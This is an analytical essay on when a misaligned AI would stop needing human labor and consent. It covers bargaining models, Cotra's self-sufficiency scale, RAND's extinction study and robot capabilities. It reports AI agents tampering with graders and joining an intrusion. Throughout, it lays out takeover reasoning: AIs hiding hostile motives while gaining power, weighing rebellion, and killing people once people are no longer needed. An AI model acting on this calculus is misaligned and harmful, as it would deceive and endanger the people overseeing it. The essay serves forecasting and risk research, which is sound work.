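# When a misaligned AI would no longer need human labor or consent: the milestones, their order and how to recognize them

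## Why a misaligned AI might keep people prosperous, and for how long

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and the public would reject. Those goals need not involve ill will. In the best-known thought experiment, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a very capable AI aims only to produce paperclips, and people matter to it only so far as they help or hinder production. Much of the writing on AI risk asks when such a system could overpower everyone, which is a separate question from when it could do without them. Today's AI systems run on chips that people make, in buildings that people repair, on electricity from plants that people operate, and they run only as long as people allow it. While an AI depends on human labor and permission, it has reason to keep people healthy, paid and content, even if it has no concern for their welfare.

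Reasons of this kind are instrumental, meaning they favor doing something because it serves another goal, not for its own sake. A haulage firm in 1900 that saw its horses purely as equipment still paid for oats, stabling and a vet.

Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would probably treat people kindly because their existence depended on ours, and Lo and Zhao (2026) start from this remark in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. A recent forum post, *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, argues similarly that hardware often breaks and the supply chain behind it would be expensive and risky to replace, so an AI does better by keeping people around and looking after them.

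The argument does not require an AI to have feelings about anyone. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats an AI's preferences as a summary of what the system reliably does and makes no claim about its inner states. In that sense, current systems already act against their makers' purposes. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 joined an intrusion into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is good evidence of misbehavior but much weaker evidence of the long-range planning that the rest of the argument assumes.

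### Labor and consent

People supply an AI with two things, and the difference matters because different machines would replace them.

Human labor here means the physical and mental work that AI systems rely on, directly or through suppliers, from the technician who swaps a failed power supply to the farmer who feeds the technician. A post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes how extensive this reliance is. Grid equipment breaks, and people have to manufacture the spare parts. The chips last about five to seven years. A handful of firms around the world make replacements, and much of what their engineers know is unwritten and learned through apprenticeship. An AI that killed everyone today would therefore destroy itself too. It could try to learn the necessary skills first, but it would have to practice them, and people could spot a practice run at chip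 manufacturing much more easily than a hidden motive. One reader objected that the post overstates these problems because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side. That is a fair criticism of the details, but the AI would still depend on human labor.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, expects that even an AI too strong for any government to punish, ruling people with nowhere to flee, would gain more by taxing them than by seizing everything they made. Taxation here means taking a share and leaving people enough to keep producing. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that seizure yields 100 now and 10 in every later year, because people with nothing to gain stop working, while taxation yields 40 every year. Taxation is then better for the AI if it values next year's output at more than two-thirds of this year's, since (100 − 40) / (100 − 10) = 2/3.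 Thompson expects an AI to exceed that threshold easily, because software that can be backed up has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies ahead. In Thompson's account, even an AI that enslaved people would provide health care and education wherever these raised output.

An AI that needs human labor has a reason to keep people able to work, but that may take much less than prosperity. In Mohseni's model, an AI with overwhelming bargaining power gives people only what keeps them working, or what they would have had if bargaining failed, whichever is larger. Both amounts can be less than people had before AI existed.

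Human consent does more than the need for human labor to explain why an AI would want people content. Consent is the willingness of owners, officials, voters, soldiers and workers to let an AI run, expand and hold resources. While an AI has it, nobody shuts it down or fights it, and customers and governments give it access and money. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an AI deciding whether to "go rogue" as comparing its best option within the rules with its best option outside them. The value of going rogue depends on the chance of success, what the AI would gain, what it would have to do to succeed and how bad failure would be. Consent makes staying within the rules more attractive, both by improving what the AI can get there and by giving it more to lose if it goes rogue and fails.

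Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, applies similar reasoning to an AI that wants to make paperclips. At roughly human levels of ability, theft or violence could get it imprisoned or deactivated, and it makes no paperclips while deactivated, so it does better to earn money and buy them. A critic replied that an AI might still gain from, for example, secretly releasing a pandemic. The critic argued that the resulting recession would deter the AI only while human work mattered to the economy, and considered that temporary.

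The same person often supplies both labor and consent. A substation operator, for example, provides labor by keeping the current flowing and consent by not cutting it off. A robot that could do the operator's job would replace the labor, but people could still withdraw consent by cutting the power, as long as they could send someone to the switch.

While an AI still depends on people, treating them well is poor evidence that it has good motives. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) describes hostile AIs that mostly behave themselves while their numbers and power grow, much as a discontented population doesn't revolt until it has a real chance of winning.

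### The comparison

Put together, the reasoning amounts to a rough inequality. The AI keeps people prosperous while

**value of labor it cannot replace + value of consent > resources people use + risk people pose**

where every term measures how much the thing helps or hurts the AI's own goals, now and later. "Resources people use" means the land, energy, materials and computing that the AI could otherwise put to its own purposes. "Risk people pose" covers sabotage, war, and the possibility that people build a rival AI. The terms interact. Spending on people uses up resources, but it also buys consent and probably lowers the risk, so an AI following this logic would raise living standards until the next dollar spent on people brought back less than a dollar's worth of work, goodwill and safety. That point could lie well above subsistence or close to it.

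Mohseni's model contains a tighter version. Let *x* be the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let θ be the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its productivity that would survive without human cooperation, and let γ be the cost people could impose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with everything. An AI that does not care about people will accept a deal that leaves them above their old standard of living only if

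*x* < (1 − θ) + γ

The term 1 − θ mostly reflects labor, and γ reflects the part of consent that rests on people's power to do damage. Suppose people need 10% of resources. If the AI would lose 40% of its productivity without them and they could destroy another 5%, the right-hand side is 45%, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. If those two figures fall to 5% and 2%, the right-hand side is 7%, less than the 10% people need, so no such deal exists.

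Economic growth can make the deal possible again, even at 7%, if AI makes resources in human hands so productive that people need only 5% to live as they did before. The deal becomes permanently impossible only when the AI needs nothing from people and the damage they could do is smaller than the share they need. Mohseni assumes that independence rises and γ falls as AI becomes more capable, which is plausible but not proved by the model.

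Horses show what can happen when the labor term goes to zero for a population with no consent to withhold. As Mohseni recounts, the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. This didn't require any hostility toward horses, because their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. People differ from horses in that they own property, vote and hold weapons, so the consent term needs separate treatment.

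### Which terms the milestones change

Four groups of milestones would change the comparison. One is robots that can do general physical work, from wiring a building to clearing a blocked pipe. Another is making chips without people, including the machines and materials that chip plants use. A third covers power stations, data centers and their repair. The last covers armed force that needs no soldiers and, more broadly, whether orders still require someone willing to obey them. The table shows how each group would change the four terms. Its entries are inferred from the argument above, and nobody has measured them.

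| Milestone group | Labor the AI cannot replace | Consent | Resources people use | Risk people pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General physical robots | Falls across many trades at once | Falls somewhat, as strikes lose force | Cost more to forgo, as machines gain uses for them | Little direct change |
| Chips without people | Falls for a small, highly skilled workforce | Falls, as refusals to supply chips lose force | Cost more to forgo, as energy and materials can become more AI | Little direct change |
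| Power, data centers and repairs | Falls for operators and repair crews | Falls sharply if people can no longer cut the supply | Cost more to forgo | Falls, as sabotage does less lasting harm |
| Armed force without soldiers | Falls only for military work | Falls, as disobedience and resistance lose force | Little direct change | Falls |

The industrial milestones affect both sides of the inequality. An AI that still needs people to build power plants gains little by taking the electricity that keeps them warm, but once its robots can turn that electricity into more chips and robots, it has a better use for it. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith expects well-paid work to survive very capable AI but makes an exception for this case, because if energy can be turned into computing, starving people to make more AI could be advantageous.

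Military self-sufficiency lowers the value of human consent, since an AI that can defeat any army no longer needs to avoid provoking one. It also lowers the risk people pose to the AI, which is one of the main reasons to get rid of them. Nate Soares raises this risk in *But why would the AI kill us?* when he asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" The concern is weaker for an AI that people cannot hurt.

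The danger to human lives might be greatest before an AI achieves complete military dominance, when it is strong enough to attack but still vulnerable to retaliation. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger fraction of people, because they would find it harder to secure power without doing so. It adds that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies for a while.

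### Losing control, prosperity and life

Passing a milestone removes one reason for a misaligned AI to keep people prosperous without giving it a reason to harm them. Thompson points out that a self-sufficient AI would have little motive to steal from people, and that the danger would come from side effects, such as pollution, which people might be able to pay it to limit. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if the AI took nothing they had, but adds that it could hurt them without violence by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Other reasons to spare people might remain after every milestone: a slight concern for them left over from training, bargains with other powers that care whether humans survive, laws or commitments that still bind the AI, or the few resources it would take to leave them alone.

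The comparison may also not describe how an AI would behave, since it assumes an AI that has long-range goals and weighs costs and benefits sensibly. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad disputes the formal results that some authors use to argue that AIs would seek power. Carlsmith expects capable AI agents to make plans and care about outcomes by default, but finds it much less clear that seizing power would be rational for them unless they could do it very easily.

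Where many AI systems compete, a prosperous and cooperative public benefits all of them, including those that contribute nothing to it. Lo and Zhao show that natural selection among these systems then favors helpful behavior only if people direct their help toward the systems that earned it. This takes effort, which people may also leave to others. It also matters which people the AI needs, since it could depend on chip engineers without depending on the public. In one of Mohseni's worked examples, a small group that controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere stays well off until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else must rely much earlier on the AI caring about them.

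People could lose control to AI while it still needs their labor, just as an occupying army can rule a country whose farmers it needs. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI risk and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. So even if the chip industry is full of human workers, that doesn't prove that people control it.

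People could lose influence or prosperity, among other things, and the milestones affect these losses to different degrees. People lose influence when their votes, strikes, property and refusals stop changing what happens. Persuasion, bribery or gradually handing over decisions could cause this before any milestone is passed, although the loss would be much harder to reverse once armed force no longer required soldiers. Prosperity depends more on the industrial milestones, because they determine whether an AI still gains from spending on people. Prosperity could also fall earlier, if an AI found that frightened workers on low wages served it nearly as well as contented ones.

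Of the losses people could face, death is the most closely tied to AI's full self-sufficiency, at least when everyone dies. Cotra argues that AIs that killed everyone before they could keep themselves running would fail too. In Lo and Zhao's model, as long as AI systems need human help to recover from failures, a shrinking human population also weakens them, and the population never reaches zero, though it isn't guaranteed to grow. This dependence protects the species far better than it protects any particular person, since an AI could need millions of workers and still have no use for billions of others.

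Redwood Research's notes, self-described as low-effort and very speculative, estimate that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of everyone alive in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. These estimates depend heavily on a guess that there is perhaps an 85% chance the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. A commenter on the notes put the chance of AIs caring "even a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15%.

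## What counts as no longer needing people

The claim that an AI no longer needs people could mean that its software runs for a month without supervision, that robots now build its data centers, or that the machines would keep running if nobody were left alive. These could become true decades apart. Measuring progress toward any of them requires specifying which people are gone, what the machines must still do without them, for how long, and whether to count only machines already in place or also those that somebody could build.

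### If everyone died tomorrow

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the strictest test. AI systems are self-sufficient if they could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human suddenly died. The systems include the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. Cotra proposed this test because the usual milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), had become too vague to forecast. Two people can agree that AGI must handle "virtually all" mental work and still picture very different machines.

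Testing whether an AI could manage without any people at all reveals human help that a narrower test would miss. For example, a chip plant with nobody on its floor still relies on truck drivers, chemical suppliers and the crews who keep the road open.

In a post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra requires the AIs to grow as well as survive. To keep running, they would have to repair and eventually replace their power plants, buildings and chips. To multiply, they could first improve their software, for example by training small models to imitate large ones so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up new buildings and power sources. Over the long run they would need substitutes for scarce materials, ways to cope with heat and pollution from their industry,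 and protection against geomagnetic storms, which are solar disturbances that can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would take science well beyond what people know now. She does not require the AIs to make themselves smarter, although she expects they would.

Cotra's definition also depends on what companies have actually deployed. Suppose an AI could run every power station through robots, but the operators still use human crews. If everyone died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed, so it would not count as self-sufficient (though Cotra allows that it might find some creative way out). A similar definition from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin depends only on capability. Cotra prefers hers because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations within about two years of being able to, and her definition makes any substantive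 disagreement about that forecast explicit.

That choice makes danger harder to see coming, because the answer is "no" whether a company could install a capability in six months or the capability is twenty years away. So it helps to record, for each industry, both what machines do now and what they could do if the owners chose.

The imagined plague also differs from anything an AI would actually face. It leaves every power line and chip plant intact, but people fighting for their lives would probably wreck some of them, so an AI that passes the test could still lose a war. The plague comes without warning, but an AI that planned to outlive people could stockpile spare parts first. An AI that fails the test today could therefore pass it after a year of quiet preparation.

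### How much output would survive

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra replaced the yes-or-no answer with a scale that measures how much output each sector of the economy would lose if its people vanished. Every major sector today would lose 100%, she writes, as has always been the case. Without farm workers, tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle and everyone would starve, just as people would have in the year 1000.

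Losing the machines would also cut farm yields, by well over 90% in Cotra's guess. The losses from removing people and from removing machines can add up to more than 100%, because farmers and tractors make each other more productive. An industry can therefore depend almost entirely on its machines and still produce nothing without its people.

Cotra marks three points on the scale. Adequacy is the first point at which machines alone produce anything, however badly. Parity is the point at which removing the AIs would slow a sector more than removing the people. Supremacy is the point at which removing the people would raise output. Chess reached supremacy some time ago, since a person advising a chess program can only make it play worse. The invented figures below show how a sector might look at each stage, with its output at that stage set to 100.

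| Stage | Output without people | Output without AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 8 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 8 |
| Parity | 12 | 10 |
| Supremacy | 102 | 3 |

A sector at parity can still lose most of its output when its human workers are gone, as in the table, where it loses 88%. Parity means only that AI labor as a whole matters more than human labor as a whole, and people may still be better at many individual jobs.

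Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which she expects to set the pace for other sectors. She thinks AI research has not quite reached adequacy. If companies replaced all their researchers with large teams of AI agents, she expects the agents would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though nobody has a commercial reason to run that experiment. She is not sure, and would not be shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy, because tens of thousands of agents writing poor code for years might advance the field a little.

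AI production covers everything needed to produce AI, from mines and chip plants to power stations. It matters more of the two for human labor, because an AI that does all its own research still can't run without electricity. Cotra argues that supremacy in production would bring supremacy in nearly any physical task with a measurable result, because production draws on so many skills. That seems plausible for digging, building and generating power. But people would not necessarily have lost their votes or legal rights, so the scale covers human labor much better than human consent.

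Adequacy in AI production falls slightly short of self-sufficiency because machines wear out. Suppose the machines in the stack last ten years on average, so that a tenth need replacing each year. If the stack could build only 2% of itself per year without people, it would be adequate by Cotra's definition, but it would shrink by 8% a year and halve in a little over eight years. To survive indefinitely, the machines have to build replacements at least as fast as they wear out, and faster than that to meet Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency. They might improve their methods in time to reverse the decline, but the first output from an unstaffed industry would not prove that they could.

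### How many people, and which ones

An AI can meet weaker tests while still needing some people. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, discuss several of these tests in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

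The simplest weaker test is to count the people AI systems still need. Cotra guesses that today's systems need tens of millions, and Lee did not dispute this. Forty million, for example, would be about one person in 200. Cotra gives no breakdown, and anyone counting carefully would have to decide which indirect workers to include, since chip engineers need farmers, doctors and teachers for their children. She would like somebody to map everything AI systems depend on, work out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and track the number each year. She adds that once AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, a few coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough for an AI trying to take over.

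Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people an AI could need before robots can do everything. Cotra suggests a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling each of them what to do, alongside millions of robots that had already taken over most physical work. Lee agrees that an AI could direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace its workers, if people put up with it. But he thinks the AI would need far more than thousands of people, and at one point says tens of millions.

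His reason is that the remaining work is spread across many places. Even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there for the other 1%, and somebody else would have to be in the crawl space where the fiber-optic cable needs connecting. This is a good argument against calculating a headcount by adding up hours, which assumes that people can be everywhere at once. It is weaker if the robots can travel and the leftover jobs are rare enough for a few people to travel to them too.

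People's skills matter as much as their number. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines, the textbooks and the other eight billion people remain. He thinks restarting the chip plants might take decades, because the engineers' unwritten skill (tacit knowledge) would be gone.

An AI that needs a thousand particular engineers is in a much weaker position than one that needs any thousand people who can do manual work. The engineers could stop production by refusing together, but if the manual workers refused, the AI would have billions of others to ask. The headcount is a thousand in both cases, so a falling headcount is a poor measure of people's bargaining power without an estimate of how long it would take to replace the remaining workers.

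Another weaker test doesn't require growth, only that an AI could keep itself running without people until it had built the industry it lacked. An AI with a warehouse of spare parts but no working chip industry would fail Cotra's test. Yet it might keep some data centers running for several years, which might be long enough to build the missing robots and factories. The relevant measurement is unattended run time, meaning how long a plant or machine keeps working with nobody there to operate or repair it.

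### What an AI would need to kill everyone

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines what an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, explains the method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

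They examined three means:

- **Nuclear war.** An AI that launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably still leave survivors, because people are too spread out and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.
- **Engineered pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would then have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The team could not rule this out.
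- **Deliberate heating of the climate.** A few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat but found it unclear how much an AI would contribute.

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction in any of the scenarios it studied. The AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants, and persuade or deceive people into helping without noticing what they were helping with. It would also need the ability "to survive and operate without human maintainers," as quoted from the report in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

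In the pathogen scenario, the AI would have to operate without maintainers before it had killed everyone. The pathogen would kill the people who run power stations and data centers, and RAND's team expected the infrastructure that today's AI relies on to shut down. Some isolated groups would still be alive, and the AI would have to keep working long enough to find them.

RAND's requirement is weaker than Cotra's. RAND's AI has to keep running after its maintainers die, until the last survivors are dead, while Cotra's has to go on growing afterwards. An AI that would accept its own destruction would need to meet only RAND's requirement, but one that wanted to make paperclips forever would need to meet Cotra's too.

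Critics of the RAND report replied that an AI need not hurry, because taking control of a country rarely means killing most of its people. They cited the Netherlands, which surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people. An AI that gained control in a similar way could keep its human maintainers at work for as long as it needed them while it built their replacements. If it wanted to kill people after that, it could take any length of time and use any method, including methods that RAND's team did not study.

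The reply is correct that the four requirements need not all hold on the day an AI takes power. But the AI must still be able to manage without human maintainers before the last of them die, so that requirement only has to be met later. The reply also relies on the large assumption that an AI could gain secure control and keep it for decades while people ran its power stations.

*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Vermeer as calling predictions of AI-driven extinction "prophecies" because each one relies on assumptions that nobody can test. That criticism is weaker for predictions about operating without maintainers, because engineers can test how long a power station runs without staff, whereas nobody can reliably tell by looking inside an AI whether it aims to cause extinction.

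### How much a system makes for itself

All of these tests become hard to apply at the edges of an industry. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, asked where the AI production stack ends, since chips need ores and mining ores takes equipment, shipping and spare tires. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would have to do the many small, varied jobs involved. Engineers who study self-reproducing machines describe the problem more exactly using the term "closure", which means the share of its parts, materials, energy and know-how that a system produces itself.

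The idea is central to *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a NASA study from the summer of 1980. One of its teams designed a factory that would start as a seed of about 100 tons on the Moon, mine the lunar soil and use it to build a copy of itself. The designers had to work out whether the factory could make each item in it.

Parts closure means that the system can make every component it contains from materials it can obtain itself. It must also make enough of each, fast enough. A factory that makes ball bearings more slowly than its machines wear them out will eventually stop. Energy closure means that the system produces enough energy to run itself and to build its successor, including the successor's power plant. Information closure means that it holds all the designs, software and know-how needed to build, run and repair itself. Lee's missing chip engineers would be a failure of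 information closure, since every machine would still be there.

The NASA team did not insist on full closure, because some parts are very hard to make but light to carry, so it is cheaper to keep sending them from Earth. Microchips are the standard example, and precision bearings and instruments are others. Engineers call such imports "vitamins," because the system needs them in small amounts and can't make them. RepRap, a desktop 3D printer, also needs parts it can't make. It can print many of its own plastic parts, but its owner still has to buy the motors and circuit boards and put the machine together.

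Designs for self-replicating factories usually rely on imported microchips, but microchips are the main product of the AI production stack. A lunar factory could make 95% of its own parts by weight and still be unable to make a single microchip, so we would learn almost nothing from that percentage about whether AI systems could replace their own hardware. Measuring closure by weight makes a system look more independent than it is whenever the imported parts are the hardest to make.

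A partly closed system can still grow quickly. If it makes a share *c* of each new machine's mass and imports the rest, each ton of imports supports 1 / (1 − *c*) tons of new machinery. At 95% closure, that is 20 tons, so a warehouse with 50 tons of imported parts ("vitamins") would be enough to build 1,000 tons of machines. Once the warehouse was empty, growth would stop, and the existing machines would fail one after another as their imported parts wore out.

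In the preprint *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, tried to list every technology that AI and robots would need to persist without human help. He combined ChatGPT's answers with his own knowledge to produce a list of 21 technologies under five headings, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply, sensing, learning and cooperation between AIs. He then had several chatbots rate the difficulty of each from 1 (solvable within a few months to several years) to 5 (may take more than a century). They gave separate ratings for AIs with full human help, with remote help, and with no help on Earth or in space.

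Yamakawa concluded that complete self-sustainability could take more than a century at current levels of technology, though human help could greatly shorten that. The ratings summarize what chatbots in 2024 had absorbed from their training text, so they are weak evidence about dates. The list is more useful as a set of reminders, but it would make a poor score because its entries differ so much in difficulty. Reinforcement learning, which already works, counts as one entry, and so does managing the manufacture of hardware, which includes keeping chip plants running. An AI could therefore have 20 of the 21 technologies and still lack the one that takes the most work.

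He adds that people might deliberately delay AI self-sufficiency to keep the bargaining power their labor gives them, but warns that an AI intent on its own survival could take the delay as a hostile act.

### Growth without independence

The same arithmetic applies to workers. Suppose a product takes 20 one-hour tasks. A firm with 1,000 people working eight hours a day has 8,000 hours of labor, enough to make 400 units a day. If machines take over 19 of the tasks, the firm can move everyone to the one task people still do. Each unit then needs only one hour of human work, so output can rise twentyfold, to 8,000 units a day, before labor runs short.

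If those people stopped, output would fall to zero as soon as any stock of their finished work ran out. If the machines stopped instead and everyone went back to the old methods, output would fall from 8,000 to 400, a loss of 95%. On Cotra's scale this firm has not reached even adequacy, let alone parity, although it makes twenty times what it used to. An economy can therefore look almost completely automated in the growth figures while a strike could still stop it.

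The example generously assumes that all 1,000 people can do the remaining task, which is unlikely if the task is tuning a lithography machine, and that the machines, energy and materials for 8,000 units are available. The result also depends on how many hours the remaining task takes. If it took a hundredth of the original hours instead of a twentieth, output could rise a hundredfold.

Economists disagree about how fast an economy would reach such limits. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Jones and Tonetti find that growth speeds up only slowly in their model, because the tasks people still do hold back the whole economy even after machines have taken over most of the others. Under either view, the last few tasks may add little to a measure of automation, but an AI is not independent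 while only people can do them, because those people can stop everything else.

### Matching the test to the question

People who worry about AI's independence are usually asking one of three questions, and each needs a different test. The pairings of questions and tests below are inferred from the definitions above.

| Question | Test that fits | Reading that misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Could an AI kill everyone and carry on? | Self-sufficiency, including growth; survival for years if the AI could build what it lacked | Share of work automated |
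| Could people get better treatment by refusing to work? | Number of people the AI can't replace, and how long it would take to replace them | Total number of workers |
| Would it pay an AI to support most people? | What one more worker adds, compared with what that worker uses | Loss of output if all workers left |

For extinction, the strict test is the right one, because lacking a single essential input could be fatal to an AI that had killed everyone who could supply it. Human bargaining power depends mostly on how quickly the AI could replace people who stop working. Chip engineers who strike have a strong position if the AI needs ten years to replace them, but almost no leverage if it needs a week, even though output would fall to zero on the first day.

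Economic neglect is the easiest of the three to miss. Suppose the firm with one remaining human task has only enough electricity to make 2,000 units a day. It needs 2,000 hours of human work a day, or 250 people. Production would stop if all 1,000 workers left, but output would stay the same if 750 of them did. The 750 would also compete for the other 250's jobs, so even the workers the firm needed might earn very little unless they had rare skills or bargained together.

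Cotra describes supremacy as the point at which people's work in a sector is no longer worth the trouble of dealing with them or "the cost of the food they need to stay alive." To the firm, the work of each of the 750 people is already not worth that much, although the firm could not make a single unit if everyone left.

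## Robots that can do general physical work

Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and had five million in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). Most of these machines repeat one scripted movement in a workspace that engineers arranged around them. People bring the parts, clear jams and replace burned-out motors.

More robots of this kind make those people more productive without making them unnecessary. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Lee expects companies to keep pairing robots with people, because a simple robot that does 90% of a job is cheap and a person can do the rest, such as setting the box of parts beside it. Warehouses already work this way. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cartons from shipping containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Amazon's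 Vulcan arm picks and stows goods at close to human speed and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Both examples come from *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI.

The remaining jobs are varied and scattered, so building a special machine for each would seldom be worth the money. At a robotics summit in Stuttgart in September 2026, André Scholz of Siemens listed the conditions under which a factory should consider a humanoid, a robot with a roughly human shape. Among other things, the task must matter economically, repeat measurably and happen in predictable surroundings. Forberg (2026) notes in *The industrial keynotes were the substance* that most of the Siemens decision chart ends in "Don't automate". Clearing a blocked drain behind a pump house would also get that result.

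An AI that meant to manage without people would still have to get their physical work done, and the practical way to do that is with general-purpose robots. Each of these machines can do many tasks, including some it wasn't trained for, in places that weren't designed for robots. They need not look like people, but humanoids get most of the attention because mines, substations and crawl spaces already fit the human body.

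### Unfamiliar tasks

Rivière and Denain graded robots on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, using the best robot for each task. Robots that mainly move around, such as delivery robots and underwater inspection vehicles, were furthest along, since a robot can be ten centimeters off when crossing a room but not when picking up a glass. Robots that handle objects worked reliably where the owner could control the surroundings.

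Elsewhere the main obstacle was transfer, or succeeding with objects, places and tasks not seen in training. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence folded T-shirts and shorts correctly 95% of the time, but harder items such as jeans only 75% of the time. They averaged about 52% on a set of more difficult tasks, including unlocking a door with a key.

In September 2026, Figure, a California robot maker, published newer results from tests of its Helix 2.5 control software in 30 homes that the robots had never seen. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* gives the success rate as 56%. Software trained the same way but without Figure's recordings of human behavior succeeded in 9% of trials. That is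 good evidence that broader training data improves transfer, though Figure ran the trials itself. The robots had also practiced these kinds of task elsewhere, so the result is better evidence of how they handle new homes than of how they handle new kinds of work.

Factory robots do better because they repeat one task. *New Labor Clocks In*, from City News Service, reports that about a dozen humanoids load parts at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, with a success rate above 98%. They take 35 to 40 seconds per part. At 40 seconds, a robot makes 720 attempts in an eight-hour shift, so a 2% failure rate leaves about 14 failures for a person or another machine to clear up. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that the G2, a robot from the Chinese company AgiBot, had a 99.9% success rate over 140 continuous hours on an electronics line. At the same pace,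 that would leave fewer than one failure a shift. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a trial in which a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. That result is still statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as one in 760.

A robot can fail at a task without a person having to step in. In a trial at the air-conditioner maker Arcelik-LG, a humanoid picking up rubber parts succeeded 85% of the time, and nobody had to intervene. *Physical AI* (2026), a technical review, recommends keeping aborted attempts in the record and reporting separately any successes that needed help. Few companies publish both their robots' success rate and how often people had to help.

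Repair work looks more like the tasks on which robots did worst. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted to connect the cables inside a PC case, where space is tight and the view is poor. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs, but those sockets are easy to reach. No robot came close to assembling a piece of IKEA furniture that it hadn't seen before. In the closest demonstration, a robot held planks in place while a person drove all the screws.

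Long jobs also require higher reliability at each step. A repair with 20 steps, each 95% reliable, succeeds only 36% of the time if the robot can't recover from its mistakes. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time.

Teaching robots one job at a time would take too long to cover all the remaining work. Renault and its robot supplier Wandercraft told the Stuttgart summit that they need six months to teach a humanoid one industrial operation. Boston Dynamics said that five to ten hours of examples are enough to train a policy, the software that controls one behavior, but that figure covers only the demonstrations. Joachim Fetzer of FMC3 Robotics added that training data becomes outdated as machines wear and tools change. (Forberg, who reported these talks, runs a marketplace for robot training data and benefits when that data is scarce.) Cotra expects AI systems to get past this by learning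 as a resourceful technician would, reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. No robot in these trials has shown that it can learn a trade such as plumbing or electrical repair this way.

### Hands and touch

The human hand has 27 degrees of freedom, which are the independent ways its joints can move. Scholz said most robot hands have so many fewer that they can only pick things up and put them down. Cables, plastic bags and folded clothes are especially hard to handle because they change shape in the hand.

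Touch may be harder to copy than movement. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so the software lacks the data it would need to learn from. Clara Collier, who summarized his essay for Cotra and Lee, also gave the usual reply that robot hands could combine pressure sensors with infrared or other signals, much as self-driving cars add lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

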